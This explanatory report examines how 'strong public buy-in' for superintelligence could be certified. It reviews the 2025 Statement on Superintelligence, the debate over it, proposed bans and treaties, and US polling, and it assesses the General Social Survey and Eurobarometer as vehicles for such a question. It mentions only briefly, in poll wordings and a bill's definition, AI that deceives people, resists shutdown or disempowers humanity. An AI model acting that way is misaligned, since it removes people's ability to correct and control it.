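# Measuring and certifying public support for superintelligence with standing surveys and pre-registered protocols

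## What would it mean to certify public support for superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build it within the coming decade. People disagree about whether governments should let them, and one proposal makes the answer depend partly on public opinion by prohibiting anyone from building superintelligence until the public strongly supports it. Certifying public support would mean declaring, based on evidence and a procedure set in advance, that the public does strongly support it. Opinion surveys are the obvious source of evidence, since governments and newspapers already use them to find out what a population thinks.

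The proposal comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence published online in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. (The forum user plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, posted a link to it on the 22nd.) The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in", here called the public-support condition. The definition of superintelligence given above also comes from the Statement. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice.

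Two open letters from 2023 asked for simpler things than the 2025 Statement does. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* recounts that the center's own letter was meant to establish agreement that AI carries a risk of extinction, while an earlier letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a specific policy with a clear time frame, a pause in training the most powerful systems. The pause was to last at least six months, and the date alone would show when that minimum had passed. The 2025 Statement sets conditions instead, so somebody has to judge whether they hold.

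The Statement does not specify who that would be. Its website does not specify how to measure public buy-in, what level would count as strong, or whose public counts. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), does not clarify these points, and it slightly loosens the definition of superintelligence to AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. In the release, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, describes it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which leaves out the public-support condition.

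Even so, the organisers have already used a survey to judge the condition. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the institute released the Statement alongside its own polling of Americans. (Transformer's publisher receives donations from the institute.) In the press release, Hardin cites that poll as evidence that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in, and the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, says that his organisation, unlike the AI developers, asked humanity whether this was acceptable. The organisers therefore accept a poll as evidence that the condition is unmet, but they have not described a poll that would show it had been met. This omission does little harm while support is far below every plausible threshold, but it would start to matter if support rose.

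### The dispute over the vagueness

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan, attacked the Statement soon after it appeared, complaining that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the exchange that followed.

Ball set out his reasoning more fully in a debate with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. A ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and Ball expects any plausible definition to cover systems that most people would want, such as one that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and reasoned about law better than any lawyer. He also argues that the ban would be hard to lift safely, because researchers can establish that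 superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of it in a constrained setting. Under a ban, only a specially authorised group could do that work. People who thought they were signing for caution would therefore have supported giving that group a monopoly, perhaps as a global cartel of governments.

The word "until" troubled Ball. He wrote that he would have kept quiet if the Statement had demanded that nobody ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory and former OpenAI employee, who had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

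Scott Alexander, another blogger, defended statements of intent that come before any plan, arguing that they let people discover how many others share a concern and that specific proposals can follow. He also asked why the arrangement that Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark replied that campaigners demanded a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. In the debate Tegmark went further and called the vagueness deliberate, "a feature" of a text meant to show that most people want some restriction. He said experts could then consult everyone affected and draft the law.

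This seems right as a defence of signing, since people can reasonably demand a law before anyone has drafted it. But the child-labour comparison fits the start of a ban better than its end. A legislature has to define "child" to pass a ban on child labour. But a legislature could ban superintelligence and leave "strong public buy-in" undefined for years, until developers wanted the ban lifted and each side knew which definition suited it.

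The debate hardly touched on the public-support condition. The host, Liron Shapira, read it out, and Tegmark cited a poll figure, but neither they nor Ball asked how to measure support. Tegmark then described a scheme that resembles the US Food and Drug Administration, in which companies would present quantitative evidence of harms and benefits to independent experts, who would approve or reject a system. This would serve the scientific condition but give the public no role.

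Ball imagined a law under which the Supreme Court would vote on each new model, considering only whether it was likely to take over the world. He said such a law would not worry him much, though he would not support it. A panel of union representatives and other interested parties might well reject the same model if asked whether it would be good for the economy. Survey results can also depend on who answers and exactly what they hear. Ball also said that the founders of the United States distrusted "raw democratic impulse" and created deliberative bodies to check it, which is an objection to the public-support condition itself, however well support is measured.

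A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to television, had ever met the two conditions. The comment offers no evidence about past public opinion, and for most of those inventions none can exist. But it does identify a way the public support condition could fail. If no realistic level of support would count as strong, a prohibition "until" there is strong support would be permanent.

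### How other proposals would end a ban

Some politicians explicitly call for a permanent prohibition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders' office called it "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The performance test is much easier to meet than the Statement's, which requires a system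 to beat all humans at nearly everything. Individuals who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The bill would also pause advanced AI development more generally until a new federal agency is running, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary lists no condition for lifting the ban on superintelligence, such as public support or scientific agreement. Sanders said in the announcement that the American people and people throughout the world "must determine that future". Under his bill, Americans would do so by electing a Congress that keeps or repeals the law, and surveys would have no formal standing.

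The most detailed plan for carrying out the Statement does not appear to make public support a condition of its draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes both of the Statement's conditions and proposes a treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. The treaty would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system and would put large clusters of AI chips under inspection. It would have unlimited duration. A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters when it left. Amendments would take effect by consensus of an Executive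 Council whose initial members are the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues list conditions that governments might set for lifting the restrictions: a safety research field with years of success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single, globally monitored development project. Governments might also want progress on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. The treaty's list thus keeps the slogan's scientific condition but omits public support.

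The omission is common. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined the little-studied question of how such agreements might end. None of the existing treaties he reviewed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. He then compared seven kinds of exit arrangement for an AI agreement, ranging from a fixed time limit to progress in preparedness, but none was based on public support. He does cite opinion polls as evidence that the public in the United States and Britain might back limits on AI, and the Statement's organisers also cite polls when discussing whether to impose restrictions.

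Public support seems an awkward exit condition by the standards Finke uses to rate the seven arrangements. He gives most weight to accuracy, meaning that an exit condition should track whether the risks have fallen. Public support measures consent and tracks risk only loosely, if at all. He also wants a condition to hold up against parties with money at stake, who will try to satisfy it whatever its purpose. Kokotajlo, in the exchange that thezvi collected, remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company needed "to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI at roughly human level across all kinds of tasks), because otherwise people would be angry and would not let it build the technology. If a survey result could lift a ban, persuading the people who answer surveys would become a commercial priority. Public support could do rather well on another of Finke's standards, verifiability,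 which requires that it be unambiguous when a condition has been met. A survey number can meet that standard, but only if somebody has fixed beforehand which number counts, from which survey, and what follows from it.

### The four parts of a certification

Certifying public support in practice would require a way to measure it, a protocol fixed in advance, a rule for deciding whether support is sufficient, and someone to certify the result, none of which the Statement provides.

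The instrument is most likely a survey, which estimates what a population thinks by putting the same questions to a sample of it. How reliable the estimate is depends heavily on how people are chosen. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, as when a survey organisation draws home addresses at random from a complete list. Because those chances are known, statisticians can calculate how far the result is likely to differ from the true figure by chance alone. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who have volunteered to take online surveys, from which a pollster draws respondents to match the population on characteristics such as age, sex and region. Panels are quick and cheap, but volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways the matching does not cover. For a question about AI, an obvious possibility is that they differ in how much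 time they spend online.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error that comes from surveying a sample instead of everyone. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* say yes, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents evenly divided, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and about 95 in 100 such samples give a result within two standard errors, roughly 3 points, of the true figure. Halving the standard error takes four times as many respondents. The formula covers only chance error. A slanted question or a group that refuses to answer can shift the result by much more, and a larger sample does not correct this.

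A single survey also measures opinion at only one moment, whereas a ban might run for decades. A standing survey is a programme with lasting funding and governance that asks the same questions at regular intervals for years, such as the General Social Survey in the United States or the European Union's Eurobarometer. A tracking poll repeats an identical question at short intervals, perhaps weekly or monthly, to follow change. Certification might benefit from both the continuity of standing surveys and the speed of tracking polls.

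The protocol is meant to stop people from choosing their method after seeing the results. A company could try five wordings of a question and publish only the one that drew the most support, or a campaign group could publish only the one that drew the least. Either figure could be genuine and still mislead. Pre-registration is the standard safeguard. Before collecting any data, researchers put the questions, sampling and planned analysis in a public, time-stamped record, so anyone can later compare what they did with what they promised.

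Even a perfect survey yields only an estimate, so certification needs a rule for deciding whether the threshold has been met. If the threshold is 60 per cent and a random sample of 1,000 people shows 62 per cent in favour, two standard errors either side give a range of about 59 to 65 per cent. The result passes if the rule uses only the estimate, but fails if the whole range must lie above 60. Choosing between these rules means choosing which mistake to risk. Certifying support when the population's true level is below the threshold could open the way to something that nobody can undo, while failing to certify support that does meet the threshold prolongs the ban. The rule must also name the population, because the institute's poll covered one country while Aguirre spoke of humanity.

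The certifier is the person or body with authority to declare that the threshold has been met. Without one, a survey result has no official effect, and each side can keep quoting the poll it prefers. A legislature, a statistical agency or an independent commission might do the job. A ban can begin before the certifier is chosen. Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the exit conditions and the member states then accept or reject them. If they cannot agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. The Statement's wording points to a different default, in which the prohibition stays until there is strong public buy-in. If no one has the authority to declare that this support exists, the prohibition stays regardless of what the public thinks.

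## What have polls on superintelligence found, and could any of them certify support?

American pollsters have asked the public about AI many times since 2025, and nearly all the results lean towards caution. But they have rarely asked whether people support building superintelligence, which is what a certifier would want to know. Many of their questions are about AI in general, while others are about a particular pause or bill, or whether companies should be building superintelligence today.

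### What the pollsters asked

The survey that the Statement's organisers cite comes closest to testing the public-support condition. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, ran it for the Future of Life Institute shortly before the Statement appeared. According to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is nearly the Statement's definition of superintelligence. They also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, that proponents expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. Sixty-four per cent said such AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. The firm classed these people as "not bought in". It classed the 16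 per cent who wanted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible as "bought in", and another 16 per cent as "ambiguous".

The same firm surveyed registered voters in late September 2026. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and that 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The drop from 64 to 58 per cent does not necessarily mean that opinion softened, because the earlier survey covered adults whether or not they were registered to vote, and its 64 per cent includes people who would accept superhuman AI once somebody had confirmed its safety. Those people could reasonably answer either way when asked simply whether they oppose companies building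 it.

In a Data for Progress poll reported in September 2026, 68 per cent of likely voters supported legislation proposed by Sanders and Casar, and 25 per cent opposed it (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026). Data for Progress is a progressive polling firm, and Common Dreams does not say who paid for the poll. It also paraphrases the question without quoting it. The paraphrase combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent prohibition of superintelligence. If the question did the same, respondents who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both.

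It is also unclear what respondents understood by superintelligence. Common Dreams describes it as programs that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down, whereas the definition from Sanders and Casar also covers systems that merely match people. Data for Progress released its results on 9 September, two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill (covered in PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026), so respondents can only have judged an outline of it.

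Two further polls asked about holding back AI that is more capable than people. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a summer 2025 survey in which the company told adults that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Of those asked, 36 per cent strongly favoured the idea and 31 per cent somewhat favoured it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates regulating advanced AI, reports that 82 per cent of likely voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled.

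Pollsters have also found widespread worry about AI, though worry is a poor guide to what people want done. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 per cent of adults were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI might threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But in a poll of 3,008 registered voters described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and only 6 per cent named it among their top two issues, so almost everyone who expected extinction prioritised other issues. If "strong" public buy-in means strongly felt as well as widespread, the percentage in favour will not be enough to establish it.

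In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of adults said AI in the United States was developing too quickly. Seven months earlier, 63 per cent gave the same answer in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). But 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone AP-NORC questioned chose one of its three answers. Among people who gave a view, the "too quickly" share was 75 per cent in Pew's poll and 66 per cent in AP-NORC's. Opinion may have shifted, or the difference may come from the wording and answer options, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. These questions about pace do not measure support for superintelligence, since people may find AI too fast and still want superintelligence eventually, or accept the present pace and never want it.

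The table sets the main results side by side.

| Poll | Fieldwork or release | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults, by text message and panel | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64% never or not until safe; 16% ambiguous; 16% bought in |
| Bryson Gillette, reported by Mousicos | Late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
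| Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams | Released 9 September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders–Casar proposal | 68% support; 25% oppose |
| Verasight | 30 July to 4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | 67% favour; 16% oppose; 17% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute | 10 to 11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, from web panels | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% agree |
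| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned; 25% not |
| Quinnipiac University, same poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | What AI companies should do about pace (four options) | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | Pace of development | Slow it, but do not stop it |
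| AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults, from a probability-based panel | Pace of development | 64% too quickly; about 25% about right; 8% too slowly |
| Pew Research Center | 17 to 23 February 2026 | Adults | Pace of development | 63% too quickly; 19% about right; 2% too slowly; 16% not sure |

### Pauses, bans and the alternatives to them

Several of the questions in the table include a condition for ending the pause. Verasight's pause would last until regulations were stronger. The AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted companies to demonstrate control, and Bryson Gillette's could choose to wait for confirmation of both control and safety. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety "can be evaluated", which is a much lower bar than confirming safety, since evaluators might find that a system is dangerous. None of these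 conditions requires the public to agree to end the pause. Somebody who supports one of these pauses has therefore given no opinion on the public-support condition, and might be happy to leave the decision to engineers or regulators.

Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 people to choose between pairs of policies. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and 17 per cent chose no regulation. When the same people were offered mandatory safety and security standards as the alternative, only 21 per cent chose a ban and 66 per cent chose the standards.

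A similar problem affects questions that let people support several policies at once. In the 2025 survey, 73 per cent of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe. (A separate question produced the 64 per cent who were "not bought in" to superhuman AI.) These percentages add up to 137, so at least 37 per cent of adults must have supported both policies. People can reasonably prefer either policy to what is happening now, but a government has to pick one. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose the option closest to their own view, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent chose stopping. CBS News found the same preference.

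The apparent gap between the parties varies just as much. Support for the Sanders–Casar proposal was 72 per cent among Democrats and 63 per cent among Republicans, a gap of nine points. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap on whether AI is developing too quickly. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, the parties were five points apart, at 88 and 83 per cent. If strong support were defined as support in both parties, whether a poll found it could depend on the question asked.

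### What the 64 per cent contains

The best-known figure on superintelligence, 64 per cent, combines two opinions. In the 2025 survey, 30 per cent of adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, which leaves about 34 per cent who would allow it after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. Both groups oppose building it now, so there is some reason to add them together in a poll about the present. Once scientists agreed that it was safe, the two groups would presumably disagree about whether to build it.

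Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the 64 per cent figure in two ways. One sentence gives it as the combined share who want development either never or only after proof of safety. Another gives it as the share who think development should wait for scientific agreement, then adds "or should never be developed at all", which makes it sound as if supporters of a permanent ban were additional to the 64 per cent. Scientific agreement is also a more specific requirement than the confirmation in the polling firm's summary. A reader who sees only the institute's account could easily conclude that almost two-thirds of Americans endorse the Statement's scientific condition, when the figure for conditional acceptance is nearer one-third.

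The institute also reports that only 5 per cent support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", counting only people who wanted the technology developed as quickly as possible. The firm's own category for people bought in to continued development "under current conditions" also includes those who favoured normal business processes, and it comes to 16 per cent for superhuman AI. Support for the status quo is low on either count, but the second figure is about three times the first solely because it includes more of the answers.

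The survey gives a rough idea of how far support could rise if the safety condition were met:

- With nobody changing their mind, support is the 16 per cent who are already bought in.
- If everyone who wanted to wait for safety then said yes, it would reach 50 per cent.
- Adding all of the ambiguous group would bring it to 66 per cent.
- The remaining 4 per cent fall into none of the firm's three groups. If they said yes too, support would be 70 per cent, and only the people who had answered "never" would still be opposed.

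Actual support would probably be well below the upper figures. A person who says "not until it is safe" has named one requirement and may have other objections, such as the loss of work or the concentration of power. If half of the people waiting for safety came to support superintelligence and nobody else did, support would be 33 per cent. On the other hand, some people may say "never" because they cannot imagine anyone controlling such a system, and proof of control might change their minds. The 2025 survey does not distinguish them from people who object on principle.

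Polls about building superintelligence now can show reasonably well that the public-support condition is unmet in the United States. In September 2026, 58 per cent of registered voters were opposed, so at most 42 per cent could have been in favour. Even if weighting had doubled the variance of that estimate, two standard errors would be only about 4.4 points, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to have hidden a majority in favour. Certifying support, however, would require people to say yes to a specific proposal when they had the evidence about safety. A fall in opposition from 58 to 40 per cent would not be enough, because many of the people who had stopped objecting might be unsure.

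People's expectations can also be a misleading guide to their support. In the 2025 survey, 67 per cent thought superhuman AI would be developed but only 16 per cent were bought in, so most of those who expected it were not bought in. Some people might resign themselves to the technology and stop opposing it, even though they still do not want it.

It is also hard to predict how public education would affect support. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on what they knew about current AI. Among high scorers, 72 per cent were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49 per cent of low scorers. This suggests information makes people more cautious, but the scored items included AI's ability to deceive people and resist being shut down, so a high score partly reflects having heard alarming things about AI. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more supportive, with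 46 per cent backing unrestricted development of advanced AI. Developers and their critics could so both call for a better-informed public and expect to gain from it.

### Four requirements for a certifying poll

To certify support, a poll would have to repeat an identical question, have a sponsor with no stake in the answer, follow a protocol published beforehand, and state a threshold in that protocol. None of the polls described here meets all four requirements.

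None of the pollsters appears to have asked the same question about superintelligence twice. Bryson Gillette polled again in September 2026, a year after its first survey, but asked a different question of a different population. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, so even if the question had been identical, the result would not have been directly comparable with the 2025 figure for all adults.

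Repeating a poll question is not difficult. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people in the same words in April 2025 and March 2026 how much they felt they knew about AI, and the share answering "hardly anything" went from 17 to 19 per cent. Quinnipiac has also tracked the share who expect AI to do more harm than good. The Future of Life Institute quotes 44 per cent from Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, and the figure was 53 per cent in September 2026, little changed from March. It would be valuable to measure such changes in opinion on superintelligence, but one pollster would have to keep asking about it.

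The second requirement is hard to meet because the organisations that have asked most directly about superintelligence tend to have an interest in the subject. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition and the AI Policy Institute wants regulation. Bryson Gillette, which ran a 2026 survey, had worked for the Future of Life Institute the year before, and the backer of the Data for Progress poll is unnamed. Quinnipiac, AP-NORC, Pew, YouGov and CBS News have no obvious stake in a ban, but their results concern AI in general. Verasight comes closest to combining independence with a direct question, since it is a survey company and its question described AI that outperforms humans at most tasks. But that is a weaker standard than the Statement's, and the question was about a pause rather than a ban.

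A company unhappy with the institute's result could dismiss it by pointing to who paid for the survey, and a certificate has to withstand that kind of attack. The sponsor's interest does not make the result false, though. The survey presented benefits as well as risks, and 67 per cent of respondents thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, so it was probably not designed only to frighten people.

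On the third requirement, the better pollsters disclose their methods after polling. AP-NORC published a topline document and a methodology statement with its results. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the institute weighted its sample by factors including past vote, education and whether respondents passed attention checks. But none of the pollsters appears to have published its questions and planned analysis before fieldwork. Bryson Gillette may have chosen its groupings of "bought in", "ambiguous" and "not bought in" before the poll or after seeing the answers. The firm's report also gives inconsistent figures for the share bought in to expert-level AI, meaning AI that performs as well as skilled human experts. Its summary puts the share at just under one in ten, while a later page gives 17 per cent.

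A protocol would also have to say how to calculate the uncertainty. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, which is the figure for a simple random sample of 2,000 people. AP-NORC questioned slightly more people but reports a wider margin of 2.9 points. Weighting a sample to match the population usually makes estimates less precise. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and clustering raise the variance above that of a simple random sample, and AP-NORC's margin implies a design effect of about 1.9. The same factor would widen Bryson Gillette's margin to 3 points. This changes little with opposition at 64 per cent, but it could matter for a result close to a threshold. The firm also says it selected all its respondents at random, but it does not say from what list. If the list was a panel of volunteers, the respondents were not a random sample of the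 public.

None of the pollsters stated a threshold, and they had no reason to, because nobody had asked them to certify anything. They also polled only people in the United States. The Future of Life Institute called the 64 per cent a "strong consensus" and the 73 per cent for robust regulation "overwhelming support", but it chose those words after seeing the results. If a future poll found 64 per cent in favour of building superintelligence, developers could cite the institute's use of "strong" to claim that they had strong public buy-in.

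## Could the General Social Survey or the Eurobarometer carry the question?

No pollster appears to have asked the public the same question about superintelligence twice. The General Social Survey (GSS) has repeated questions on other subjects in the United States since 1972, and the Eurobarometer has done so in Europe since 1974. Either could carry a question about superintelligence, but each would be awkward for a certifier. Academics decide what goes into the GSS, which makes it fairly independent, but a new question takes more than two years to produce a result. The Eurobarometer can produce a result within weeks, but the European Commission, which also makes and enforces AI policy, chooses its questions.

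### How the General Social Survey works

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, runs the GSS. Most of the funding comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government agency for basic research. NORC carried out the survey almost every year until 1994 and roughly every two years since.

The National Science Foundation's *General Social Survey Competition* invited organisations to bid to run the 2026 and 2028 rounds. The winner would have to question 2,500 new respondents in each round, get a response rate of at least 50 per cent, and release the data within 12 months of collecting them. The survey covers adults who speak English or Spanish and do not live in institutions such as prisons. A face-to-face interview lasts between 90 minutes and two hours. About 45 minutes go to the core, a set of questions that return regularly, and the rest goes to topical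 modules and an international questionnaire. A superintelligence question would produce a long series only if it were in the core or in a module that somebody kept paying for.

A Scientific Advisory Board of scholars reviews the survey's operations and helps choose and develop new content. The existing board nominates new members, who usually serve for four years. No politician or company is entitled to a seat, which is a good start for a survey whose results might determine whether companies can build superintelligence.

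The General Social Survey recently missed its response target. *GSS 2024 AmeriSpeak Oversample* (Wells, Sparkman and Bautista, 2026) reports a response rate of 44.6 per cent for the main 2024 sample, with 3,309 completed interviews, which is still very high for a poll. The survey also added some members of AmeriSpeak, NORC's probability-based online panel. The response rate for that group was 3.5 per cent, counting as nonrespondents everyone who had declined to join the panel or had left it.

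A bigger worry for a certifier is that NORC has changed how it collects answers. Interviewers used to visit respondents at home. The pandemic forced the survey online in 2021, and since 2022 people have answered face to face, on the web or occasionally by phone. NORC's *What's New in 2024* asks researchers to warn readers that apparent changes in opinion since 2021 may come partly from the new methods. The mix of methods changes again in the 2026 round. According to HigherGov's *GSS*, a copy of the federal award record, NORC planned to invite people by post to answer online first, and hoped to reach 4,000 of them.

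In 2022, NORC tested part of the problem by randomly assigning people to be offered either the web questionnaire or a face-to-face interview first. NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) reports that both sequences gave equivalent estimates. But people in both groups could end up answering either way, so the experiment does not show that people would give an interviewer the same answers they would give online. Wells and colleagues compared the panel members, who all answered online, with the main sample. Black respondents in the two samples differed significantly on 38 of 144 questions, and Hispanic respondents on 35. Many of the differences were on social issues and confidence in institutions, and a question about superintelligence touches on both.

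Adding the panel members changed 91 per cent of the national estimates by one percentage point or less, though panel members made up only about a sixth of the combined sample. A small shift would be harmless in most research, but if support were within a point or two of a threshold, the losing side would have good reason to blame the change of method.

The GSS already includes three questions about AI, listed in NORC's *Quick Guide to Variables in the 2024 GSS Cross-section (Release 3a)*. They appeared on only two of the survey's three questionnaire versions, so roughly a third of respondents never saw them. They came from the International Social Survey Programme, in which research teams in different countries ask the same questions. In the wording given in ISSP (2023), people said how worried they were that machines and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years, and how comfortable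 they would feel having an operation performed by a robot or riding in a driverless car. The questionnaire defines AI as the ability of a robot or computer "to perform tasks commonly associated with humans", which is broad enough that it would cover much factory machinery. Nothing in the questionnaire concerns AI that outperforms people at everything.

### From proposal to published result

Anyone who wants a new question on the GSS can either pay for it or enter a competition for free space. NORC's *Guidelines for Paid Supplements to the GSS 2026* describe the paid route. A proposal can be for a single question or for a module of up to about 15 minutes, and it should explain:

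- why the topic belongs in the survey;
- what exactly people would be asked, if the wording is ready;
- how the questions have performed elsewhere; and
- who will pay.

The board and the survey's lead researchers discuss each proposal at one of their two meetings a year. They may accept it, ask for changes, assign a board member to help develop it, or fold it into a larger module. They judge it first on scientific quality and also want the data to be useful to many people besides the sponsor. They welcome experiments in which random groups of respondents get different wordings, which would help with a subject as unfamiliar as superintelligence.

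The guidelines set a deadline of 5 March 2023 for the 2026 survey, which is probably a mistake. NORC's *Call for Proposals to Add Questions to the 2026 GSS*, which covers the free competition for the same survey, sets a deadline of 10 February 2025. March 2023 would have suited the 2024 round, and some of the guidelines' examples still use 2024, so the deadline seems to be left over from an earlier version. A sponsor should allow a little over a year before fieldwork and check the date with NORC.

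The board picked promising proposals from the competition in spring 2025, and NORC tested them, partly through interviews about how people understood the questions. A fuller trial followed in the summer, and the board was to make its final choice of proposals for the survey in the autumn.

The 2026 General Social Survey has already started, and selected households log in through NORC's *Welcome to the 2026 General Social Survey!* (2026). The first realistic opening for a superintelligence question is therefore 2028. NORC collected the 2024 data between April and December of that year and had released them by June 2025. On the same schedule, a proposal submitted in February 2027 would produce a result in mid-2029, about 28 months later.

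The free competition is poorly suited to certification, even for someone willing to wait. NORC says the winning questions are unlikely to appear in later rounds and will probably go to a web follow-up of about 1,000 respondents instead of the main survey. NORC also wants questions whose answers vary enough to be worth analysing. If 95 per cent of Americans supported superintelligence, the board might see little reason to keep the question, even though that result would be very useful to a certifier.

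A paid question avoids some of these problems, since a sponsor can ask for the full sample and fund the question again every two years. But it matters who the sponsor is, and the Future of Life Institute or an AI company could offer to pay. The board's control over content would limit either one's influence over the wording. However, NORC typically thanks its sponsors collectively, so a certifier would have to insist on naming the one who paid for this question.

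The board's control also has a drawback, because the board can require new wording after the trials, in consultation with the proposer. Anyone writing a certification protocol would have to wait for the board's final decision before fixing the question, and then publish the protocol in the few months before fieldwork began.

### Will the funding last?

The National Science Foundation planned a single award of between $14 million and $16 million to cover four years and two rounds of the survey, in 2026 and 2028. But the award record in its *GSS* lists $7,998,747 for the two years from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2027.

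The agency halved the length of the commitment without cutting the yearly rate. The award works out at about $4.0 million a year, and the plan implied between $3.5 million and $4.0 million. The agency had also planned a continuing grant, which signals an intention to fund later years, but the record lists a standard grant, which does not. On this award alone, the money runs out months before fieldwork for the 2028 round would begin.

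The NSF may well renew the GSS award. HigherGov's *General social survey competition 2022/2024* shows that the previous award began at $5.1 million and reached $16.9 million as the agency added to it. Congress and the NSF have also kept the survey going for more than 50 years, through many changes of government. But a prohibition on superintelligence might last for decades, and a certifier who relied on the GSS would need its funding to be renewed each time it expired.

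It also gives the federal government an easy way to avoid an unwelcome result. Officials could let the grant lapse instead of interfering with the question. A wealthy sponsor could guarantee money for the superintelligence question, but that would be of little use if the survey no longer existed.

### How the Eurobarometer works

The European Commission, the EU's executive, commissions the Eurobarometer. According to ICPSR's *Eurobarometer Survey Series*, a guide from an American archive of social science data, networks of research institutes carry out the surveys for the Commission's communication department. The name covers three kinds of survey, which differ enough that readers can tell little about how good a figure is from the phrase "a Eurobarometer found".

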